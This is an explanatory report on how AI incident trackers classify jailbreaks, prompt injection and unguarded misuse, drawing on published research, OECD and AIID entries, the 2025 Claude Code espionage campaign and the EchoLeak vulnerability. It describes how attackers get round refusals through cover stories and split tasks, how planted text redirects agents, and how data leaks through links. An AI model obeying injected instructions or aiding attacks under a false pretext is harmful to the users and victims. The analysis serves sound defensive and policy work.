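# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and misuse without safeguards in AI incident records

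## What incident trackers record, and the three kinds of event

An AI incident tracker is an organisation or database that collects and classifies reports of events in which AI systems contributed to harm. Trackers record what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. Some also try to record how the harm came about, and people often confuse three explanations. In a jailbreak, a user finds an input that gets a system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. In unguarded misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, and the system has no working safeguard against that use.

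The three kinds of event call for different fixes. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can train the system to refuse more reliably. Limiting what an assistant can do after it reads untrusted text may help more against prompt injection. Neither measure affects a model that an offender runs without safeguards on their own computer.

AI incident trackers take their purpose from older industries. Aviation authorities record accidents in shared databases and study them, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*. Computer security has a shared catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability a standard identifier. AI has several trackers, but they don't follow a common set of rules.

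### Four trackers

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Reports of the same event share one incident number. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, drew on more than 750 incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) covered 962 incidents and their 4,743 reports, and the database has since grown to about 1,600 incidents. Most new incidents come from a few contributors. The database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 and the next named contributor with 93.

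The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It is now an open resource, independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It also takes submissions from the public and reviews them against set criteria. Its scope is wider than AIID's. Its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, covers both cases of demonstrable harm and cases in which secrecy about a system contributed to a public backlash. In September 2024 the repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

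The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, formerly the AI Incidents Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that is almost entirely automated. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event. A small language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label each article, and the event takes the most common label, so an "incident" becomes a "hazard" if two of its three articles describe a hazard. About 1,000 events enter this process each day. The OECD gives the number that come out as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

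The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from AIID and classifies them again with a language-model pipeline that a company, Arcola AI, built and runs (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*). *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version in which one call to a language model summarised and classified each incident and a second call rated the severity of the harm.

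The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how well language models classify incidents. Two human reviewers classified 10 incidents independently and then agreed on a final set of labels, which the team compared with the output of eight models. The reviewers had disagreed a good deal at first. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. With improved instructions, the best model matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five sets of labels. This is encouraging, but ten incidents is a very small sample, and the team had tuned the instructions on the same ten.

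### Incidents, hazards and demonstrations

The trackers define "incident" differently. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines it as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The definition says "alleged" because AIID records what public sources claim and does not rule on whether each claim is true. To decide whether the AI played a part, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The OECD counts only events that led to actual harm, directly or indirectly. AIAAIC's definition, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), covers any disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that happens suddenly and becomes public.

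AIID records an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it can record a case where a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, there is usually nothing to record, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that refuses to write a scam message has produced no incident. Incident trackers therefore contain a good deal of information about safeguards that failed and very little about how often safeguards succeed.

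The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. AIID's nearest term is "issue", which refers to a harm that hasn't yet occurred or been detected. Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to prevail and planned to align AIID's term with it, but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

Demonstrations are the hardest events to classify. In a demonstration, researchers or journalists show that they can make a system misbehave, and nobody is harmed. For example, a team might alter a stop sign on a test track with no traffic so that image-recognition software misreads it. AIID normally files such work as an issue, and Atherton and McGregor advise editors to exclude proof-of-concept attacks from the incident list unless someone exploited the weakness harmfully or a real target came close to harm. Under the OECD's looser wording, a successful demonstration could count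 as a hazard because it shows that an incident is plausible. The OECD's filters also let through accounts of potential vulnerabilities that fit no definition of a discrete incident, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Li and colleagues left the OECD's monitor out of their study of 499 incidents, partly because its curation is automatic and partly because they judged its definition of an incident too broad.

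### Mechanism and harm

A mechanism is how a harm came about, as distinct from the harm itself. Suppose a fake intimate image of a student circulates at her school. She suffers the same humiliation and violation of privacy, and perhaps the same crime, whoever made the image and however they made it. A classmate may have manipulated a commercial generator that normally refuses such requests into making it, run a freely available model at home that refuses nothing, or paid for an app built to undress people in photographs. If a tracker records only "fake intimate image", the entry describes the harm accurately but doesn't distinguish these cases.

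Li and colleagues recorded each incident's harm, such as impersonation, in one column and its failure modes in another. They define a failure mode as the technical or human problem that contributed most directly to the harm. The options included hallucination (a model confidently inventing false information), malicious use and failure of safety guardrails, and coders could enter as many as applied. Malicious use and guardrail failure can easily describe the same event, since a malicious user may be the person who made the guardrail fail.

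### How a language model reads its input

Most jailbreaks and prompt injections in the trackers' scope involve language models, and both depend on how the model takes in text. For example, a letting agency might use a language model as an assistant to handle its email.

1. The company that built the assistant writes standing instructions: work for this agency, be courteous, answer routine questions from tenants.
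2. An employee types a request, such as "Deal with this morning's routine mail."
3. The assistant's software fetches the new emails and copies their text in.
4. The software joins all of this into a single sequence, with markers to show where each part begins, and converts it into tokens, which are numbers that stand for short pieces of text.
5. The model calculates which token should come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The result may be a reply to the employee, or a request to use a tool, for instance to send an email. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there.

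The developer's instructions, the employee's request and a stranger's email thus reach the model in the same form. Developers train models to give the most weight to the standing instructions and less to the user's, and to treat fetched content as material to work on rather than as orders. The markers help with this, but the model learns the ranking in training, and nothing in the basic design prevents it from following instructions in an email.

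A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a system from giving harmful help. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests. They can also add filters, which are separate programs, often smaller models, that check text going into or out of the main model. Account controls let a company verify a customer's age or identity, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Tool permissions limit what the system can do, regardless of what it writes. For example, they might let it draft emails but require a person to send them.

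Where a safeguard sits determines who can remove it. Filters, account controls and tool permissions usually belong to the service around the model and stay with the company that runs that service. Refusal training is part of the model, so it is the only one of these safeguards included when a developer publishes the model for download. The person who downloads the model decides whether to add others.

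### One theft, three mechanisms

In each of the following invented cases, an AI system writes an email that appears to come from a tenant's letting agency and says the agency has changed banks. The tenant pays her rent of €1,200 into the new account, which belongs to a thief.

In the chatbot case, the thief has an account with a commercial chatbot. He asks it for a message that impersonates the agency and tricks its tenants into paying him, and the chatbot refuses. He then jailbreaks the chatbot by putting the same request in a form that its refusal training fails to catch. The chatbot writes the message, and he sends it.

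The inbox case is a prompt injection. The thief doesn't use a chatbot himself. He emails the agency, and part of his email instructs the agency's AI assistant to notify tenants of new bank details. The developer had trained the assistant to disregard instructions in incoming mail, but this time the training fails. The assistant sends the notice from the agency's real address while an employee believes it is clearing routine correspondence.

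In the laptop case, unguarded misuse means that the thief downloads a model whose developer never trained it to refuse requests for fraudulent messages, runs it on his own computer without filters, and asks directly for the email he wants. The model writes it on the first attempt.

Four facts tell the cases apart.

| | Chatbot case: jailbreak | Inbox case: prompt injection | Laptop case: unguarded misuse |
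|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the harmful instruction? | The thief, as the system's user | The thief, as an outsider; the agency was the user | The thief, as the system's user |
| By what route? | He typed it into the chat | The assistant read it in an email | He typed it into the model |
| Did a safeguard cover the act? | Yes, training to refuse fraud | Yes, training to disregard orders in mail | No |
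| Was the safeguard defeated? | Yes | Yes | There was none to defeat |

The chatbot and inbox cases differ in who gave the instruction and how it arrived. The chatbot and laptop cases are the same in both respects and differ only in whether there was a safeguard. The inbox case would be a prompt injection even if the developer had never trained the assistant to ignore instructions in emails, because that label depends only on who gave the instruction and how it arrived.

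The tenant doesn't know which mechanism the thief used. She has only an email and a loss of €1,200, and a newspaper that interviews her can report little more. The evidence that would identify the mechanism is in the chatbot company's logs, in the agency's inbox or on the thief's laptop. Paeth and colleagues write that AIID's editors, who rely mainly on public sources, often lack such facts. They add that compulsory reporting would not fully solve the problem, because a company's logs may contain too little detail or may have been destroyed. A coder with only the tenant's story can record the fraud with some confidence, but has no grounds for choosing among the three mechanisms.

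## Jailbreaks, in which a user gets round safeguards

The chatbot company's logs would show how the thief got his email. Before calling the event a jailbreak, a coder reading those logs would need to find four things:

1. The system had a working safeguard.
2. The safeguard covered the user's request.
3. The user supplied an input designed to get past the safeguard.
4. The system then did what the safeguard existed to stop.

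Researchers' definitions are close to this one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and draw out something it would normally refuse to provide. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an answer to a prompt that asks for something the developer trained the model to avoid, by submitting a modified version of that prompt. This definition includes failed attempts, whereas a tracker counts a jailbreak only if the system complied.

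### Testing the conditions

Suppose the chatbot company relies on a filter to catch fraudulent messages, and an engineer turns it off for a weekend of maintenance. On Saturday the thief plainly asks the chatbot to write his fraudulent email, and it does. The fraud is the same, but he bypassed nothing, so this is unguarded misuse. The company's terms of service may forbid fraud, but a written rule doesn't count as a safeguard if no part of the system enforces it.

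Now suppose the filter is on, but the company set it to catch messages that impersonate banks and overlooked letting agencies. The thief's plain request succeeds again because the safeguard doesn't cover it. Whether a safeguard covers a request is hard to check from outside, because a coder seldom has a full list of what it covers. The best evidence is a refusal. If the system refuses the plain request but answers an altered version, a safeguard existed and covered the request. Wei and colleagues used this kind of check when they built a set of 317 harmful prompts, keeping only those that neither of the two leading models they tested would answer.

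Safeguards also fail when nobody tries to defeat them. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They made each request plainly and then altered it using known jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the altered ones. Three of the larger models gave unsafe answers less often to the altered requests, possibly because they detected the style of a jailbreak and refused. These percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the team selected the requests partly by how models responded to them, and its automatic graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Even so, a coder who sees a harmful answer can't assume that somebody jailbroke the system.

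The hardest case is the user who only rephrases. If the chatbot refuses the thief and then complies when he asks for the same message more politely, that is a jailbreak. He used no special technique, but he changed his wording to get what had been refused, and the definition doesn't require skill. It would not be a jailbreak if the chatbot had complied with his first, natural wording, because the safeguard would have failed without any adversarial input. The case is also different if a novelist is refused a working scam letter and then asks how such scams usually unfold, because that is a new request, which the safeguard may not cover. To tell these cases apart, a coder needs the whole conversation, including the failed attempts, and not just a screenshot of the final answer.

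### When one safeguard fails and another holds

Commercial systems often have several safeguards, and people disagree about which of them a user must defeat for it to count as a jailbreak. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5. Separate filters screened for requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and the service passed those requests to a less capable model. Soon afterwards someone who posts as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and published screenshots.

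According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a true jailbreak. The company argued that the user had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, but that the separate filters were still working. It added that some outputs came from a different model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

The objection about public information is stronger than the one about filters. Trained refusals are also a safeguard, so a user who gets past them may have jailbroken that safeguard even if every filter holds. But if the safeguard was there to stop serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the model gave none, the user didn't get what the safeguard was meant to prevent.

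Anthropic's stricter definition makes sense for a company deciding how urgently to respond, but it would work badly for a tracker. It would exclude the fraud against the tenant, which involves neither a bioweapon nor a sophisticated cyberattack. A codebook can avoid the dispute by including a field for which safeguard failed.

### Why trained refusals fail

A developer first trains a language model to predict text from a very large and varied collection, then trains it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why this process leaves refusals weak.

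They called one of them competing objectives. Training pushes the model to be helpful, follow instructions and continue text naturally, but also to refuse some requests. These goals usually don't conflict, but an attacker can word a request so that they do, for example by adding harmless-looking instructions that are hard to follow while refusing. Sometimes the pressure to comply then outweighs the pressure to refuse. The researchers tested this by changing the added instructions. When they reversed one set of instructions to encourage the usual language of refusal, the attack failed on every test prompt.

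The other weakness, mismatched generalisation, arises because refusal training covers far less material than the general training that came before it. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having been trained to refuse it in that form. It then answers much as it would answer any other request.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design new attacks, which they tried on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models. The attacks succeeded on all 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing, and on more than 96% of all the requests tested. The models date from 2023, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, published in 2026, tested mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model could resist when each was used alone.

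The two-part explanation is still a hypothesis. Attacks designed from it work, which is good evidence for it but doesn't prove that they work for the proposed reasons. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the explanation as prominent but the specific causes of failure as poorly understood.

Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem, since a more capable model has more abilities for refusal training to cover. Later testing is consistent with this. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributed the improvement in safeguards to engineering effort.

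### How robust safeguards are now

Testers often look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on many different harmful requests. By December 2025 AISI had found one in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the UK government said that the time its testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Davies said that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes.

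The balance between attackers and defenders shifted more than once in 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how. In January, Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on its latest defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, AISI published an automated method that refines an attack using only the system's visible responses. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

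The most direct comparison between companies is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. In July 2026 the team tested four companies' flagship models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 put together by experts, using requests about cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subject areas.

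| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't mean that a model is secure. Timm and colleagues also found none for GPT-5.5, which AISI had broken in six hours. They deliberately left out methods that adapt an attack by repeatedly querying the target, which may explain the difference. CNAS reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

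Knowing which AI system was involved in an incident is weak evidence of how the user obtained a harmful answer. If the model is well defended, the answer may well be the result of a jailbreak, because plain requests rarely succeed. Whoever classifies the incident has more reason to ask whether the user needed a jailbreak when the model is poorly defended.

### Whether a demonstration is an incident

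All the tests above produced jailbreaks, but none harmed anyone. The people who run incident trackers must decide whether to count such events as incidents, and the OECD monitor has often included them.

In July 2025, two days after xAI released its Grok-4 model, researchers at the security firm NeuralTrust got it to produce instructions for illegal activities. OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* classes this as an incident, on the grounds that the jailbreak demonstrates "realized harm through the AI system's outputs, not just a potential risk". NeuralTrust also got OpenAI's GPT-5 to explain how to make a petrol bomb. OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* classes this as an incident too, counting the instructions as a harm to communities, and potentially to people or property "if the instructions are acted upon". Language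 models write the reasons given in these entries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official views.

The same reasoning appears in other entries in the monitor. OECD's *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability* (2025) describes academic research as "a realized harm, not just a potential one". OECD's *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025) covers an Italian laboratory that disguised harmful requests as poetry and got past the safeguards of 25 models 62% of the time. According to the entry, the models' failures "directly led to these harms".

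This view has some merit, because producing some outputs is itself a harm. If a tester gets a system to create a sexual image of a real child or reveal a private person's address, that person has been wronged even if the tester deletes the result. Incident trackers also can't dismiss dangerous instructions from a jailbroken model as useless. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, compared with 33.1% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

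But useful instructions are dangerous because of what someone might do with them, which makes them a hazard in the OECD's terms. For an incident, the OECD requires injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Neither the Grok-4 entry nor the GPT-5 entry identifies anyone who suffered such harm. The phrase "if the instructions are acted upon" means that the physical harm hasn't happened. The only remaining claim is that text on a researcher's screen harms a community, and the entries don't explain how.

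The monitor classes some successful jailbreaks as hazards, so it does not always count the output as harm, even though every successful jailbreak produces output that a safeguard was meant to stop. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers disclosed a technique that drew harmful outputs from several companies' models. OECD's *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024) calls it a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. The monitor classed jailbreaks of Grok-4 and GPT-5 as hazards for the same reason. Explanations can also conflict within a single entry. In OECD's *NTU researchers develop 'Masterkey' AI to jailbreak ChatGPT and other chatbots* (2024), the explanation for one article treats the study as an incident because of a "realized vulnerability", while the explanation for another notes that there was no report of actual harm.

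These entries don't clearly count as incidents even under a broader definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The term suggests that intervention or luck prevented imminent harm, but NeuralTrust's researchers weren't going to throw a petrol bomb. The AI Incident Database excludes most demonstrations on similar grounds, although it has admitted some, including a test by journalists recorded as *Incident 1238*.

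Reports that combine tests with real events are harder to classify. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) covers both expert-reviewed test results and the arrest of a person who had consulted an AI system while planning an attack. The explanation refers to uses that "have led or could lead to significant harm", which blurs the monitor's own distinction between incidents and hazards. The tests belong under hazards. The arrest needs its own entry, and a coder would have to find out whether the person jailbroke the system.

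Demonstrations are left out of the incident count, but they can still have serious consequences. Days after Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it and could extract information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic called this a potential narrow jailbreak, not a universal one. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from the public. CNAS, which describes these events, mentions no attack that used the method.

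CNAS calls such discoveries "jailbreak incidents" and proposes grading them by how many kinds of request the method unlocks, how long a task it works for, how dangerous the results are and how easily others can obtain it. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic has proposed its own scale for cybersecurity, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A demonstration can meet all four CNAS criteria without harming anyone, so a tracker could record it as a hazard, label the mechanism as a jailbreak and attach a grade of this kind.

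### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. It judged that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

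The clearest deception came at the start, when the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. They lied because Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour. In a shorter summary of the campaign, Anthropic writes instead that the operators told Claude it was itself an employee of such a firm.

The operators' software also divided each attack into small technical tasks and sent them to separate instances of Claude without revealing the wider purpose. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Claude listed the services running on a network, looked for weaknesses, checked whether login details worked and wrote up its findings. Many of the requests would have looked ordinary to a security professional, because companies pay testers to do this work on their own systems and the attackers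 mostly used standard testing tools.

Claude also carried out later tasks that are harder to see as routine, such as creating a hidden account for future access and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. The false story probably mattered more for these tasks, but Anthropic published none of the prompts, so outsiders can't tell which requests would have succeeded without the story.

The false story counts as a jailbreak, because Claude was trained not to help with cyberattacks, the users wrote an input to get round that training, and Claude then helped with the attacks. It is less clear whether dividing the work into small tasks also counts, because the users could do that without lying. If the safeguard covered only individual requests, a plain request to scan a network did not bypass it, but if it covered helping with an attack, hiding the attack was a way to get round it. The second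 reading fits Anthropic's account better. Its summary describes both the false story and the divided tasks as part of "jailbreaking", while the full report calls the role-play a kind of "social engineering".

"Jailbreak" describes only the part of the incident in which the attackers got Claude's help. They entered the victims' networks by exploiting weaknesses and using stolen login details, and human operators made the final decisions about which data to take. Anthropic's monitoring, another safeguard, eventually detected the sustained activity, and the company banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

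If a codebook allows only one of the three mechanisms, jailbreak is the right choice for this campaign, because the attackers worked to get past a safeguard. A fuller entry would record deliberate espionage as the act and the jailbreak as one of the means. The victims, like the tenant, could not have supplied the detail about the jailbreak.

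## Prompt injection, in which content carries hidden instructions

The hackers in the espionage campaign were Claude's users and knew what they were asking it to do. In the inbox case, the assistant's user is an employee of the letting agency who doesn't know about the thief's instruction.

### Origin of the term

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's language model GPT-3, told to translate a passage into French, instead followed an instruction contained in the passage. A day later the programmer Simon Willison proposed calling this "prompt injection". Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a customer typed, so any customer could try to override those instructions. That same week a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3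 to answer posts about remote work, and people soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. The AI Incident Database recorded the hijacking as Incident 352, with Willison's post among the reports.

In these examples the attacker typed straight into the system. Some taxonomies call this direct prompt injection, a term that overlaps with jailbreak. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an attacker who has no access to the system and instead leaves instructions in material the system is likely to retrieve while working for someone else. They named this indirect prompt injection, and the inbox case is an example of it.

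The team built trial applications on OpenAI's models, with imitation tools for reading email, searching the web and storing notes. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever web page a user had open. In one test, planted text gave the chatbot the goal of finding out the user's name. A researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked friendly questions about work. Once it had a name, it offered a link with a code based on that name and urged the researcher to click. The planted text hadn't specified any of these tactics.

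Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were less reliable. An instruction in a code comment could influence the suggestions, but the effect was much weaker when the comment was part of a larger program.

### From an email to an action

A typical attack goes through five steps.

1. The attacker puts text where the system will find it. He can send it in an email, or leave it on a web page, in a shared document or in a calendar invitation. A person looking at the page may not see the text, because software can read parts of a page that the screen doesn't show.
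2. A user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of new mail. Some systems start by themselves whenever a message arrives.
3. The software adds the attacker's text to the same sequence as the developer's instructions and the user's request.
4. If the planted text looks like an instruction that fits the task, the model may carry it out.
5. If that takes a tool, the software runs it with whatever permissions the user or the company gave the assistant.

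Developers train models to resist at the fourth step, but they can't simply teach an email assistant to ignore every request it reads. If a tenant asks for a copy of her lease, the agency wants the assistant to send one. Her request and the thief's both arrive as email text, so the model can only use their content and context to tell them apart.

The damage a prompt injection can do depends on the model's tools. A model with tools can send messages, delete files or spend money. Even without tools, a model can mislead the person reading its answers, and Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results.

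Prompt injection can also leak data through a link. The model looks up private information, writes it into a web address on the attacker's server and shows the address to the user as a link. Opening the link sends the information to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the three conditions for this kind of theft a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send information out. A system that lacks any one of them can't leak data this way, even if planted text easily misleads the model.

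### SQL injection and the confused deputy

The name "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, an old weakness in websites. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. A poorly written website builds each command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

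Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for language models. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) acknowledged in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* having a solution for SQL injection but not for prompt injection. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the original post saying that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models.

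The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 the NCSC published a bleaker view, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, argued that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete cure. The cure for SQL injection enforces the distinction that databases make between commands and data, but a language model has no such distinction to enforce. David C expects training, markers and detection tools to make prompt injection harder, but thinks there is a good chance that they will never stop it completely.

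David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using powers he lacks. The thief's email gets the assistant to send mail from the letting agency's address, which he can't do himself. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose authority is behind each request. A language model can't check this reliably, so David C calls it "inherently confusable".

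If that is right, developers have to limit what a confused model can do. David C advises them to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can use. A simple rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the assistant could read the thief's email and draft a notice to tenants, but it couldn't send one. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly describes prompt injection as a problem that developers can't "solve" and move on from.

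### What counts as a prompt injection

A prompt injection occurs when an AI system reads content containing a third party's instruction and acts on that instruction, though the user didn't intend it to.

The request for a lease fails the second condition. A third party wrote it and the assistant acted on it, but the agency had set up the assistant to answer such requests. To apply this condition, a coder needs to know what job the user gave the system.

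The user is usually a victim, or one of several. In the inbox case, the agency may have to explain to its tenants why the notice came from its own address, and perhaps repay the €1,200. The attack also doesn't require the assistant to break any rule about content. A notice of new bank details is a normal business letter, which a filter for dangerous or abusive text would not flag. The notice does harm because the bank details are the thief's and the agency never decided to send it.

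The third condition keeps much planted text out of the incident count. In 2026 Google searched for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages. The archive gathers 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Many of the first matches were false alarms, because the search also picked up research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. The genuine examples included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search rankings and some malicious attacks, according to SecurityWeek.

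The malicious category of prompt injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Even so, Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes Google's researchers as mostly finding individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. Some pages carried commands to delete all the files on a visitor's computer, but the researchers thought these commands were unlikely to work.

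More serious attempts have followed. In July the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. A web page with hidden instructions is a hazard, but a tracker would need evidence that an agent read the page and paid, or came close to paying, before recording an incident.

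#### When the user pastes the text

A coder reading a log can mistake who wrote an instruction. Greshake and colleagues describe an attack in which a website adds extra text to whatever a visitor copies from it. If the visitor pastes the result into a chatbot without rereading it, the log shows the planted instruction as part of the visitor's own message. This is still a prompt injection, because the visitor neither wrote nor wanted the instruction.

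Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum wants the system to follow it, so the event is a jailbreak even though a third party wrote the text. Greshake and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a post persuades people to try a prompt in a language they can't read by promising an amusing answer. These users submit the text deliberately but don't know what it tells the system to do. Prompt injection is the better label for this case, since the users never intended the result.

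The security company Zenity Labs hid an instruction in a harmless-looking document. When a user uploaded the document to a ChatGPT account connected to Google Drive, the instruction could make ChatGPT leak passwords and similar secrets from the user's files. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover GPT-5 Jailbreak and Zero-Click AI Agent Attacks* (2025) covers both this demonstration and NeuralTrust's jailbreak of GPT-5. The AI Incident Database stores the article as a single report, so labeling it only as a jailbreak or only as prompt injection would be wrong for part of it.

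#### When the text asks for something forbidden

Attackers may also plant instructions to do something that a safeguard forbids. When Greshake and colleagues ran their tests, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when the chatbot read it on a web page. The check on users' messages didn't cover retrieved pages. A separate filter removed some plainly forbidden answers while the chatbot was still writing them.

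The user in such a case has made an innocent request and may be appalled by the answer. Calling the event a jailbreak would wrongly blame the user, so prompt injection is the better label if a coder can choose only one. A separate field for the safeguard that failed would preserve the information this label leaves out.

### EchoLeak, a vulnerability with no known victim

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft a weakness in Copilot that they called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee one specially written email and get Copilot to send out internal information, without the employee clicking anything.

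Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded several defences, including a classifier that Microsoft had built to detect injected instructions and then a measure that removed links. Microsoft fixed the weakness and published an advisory in June that rated it critical.

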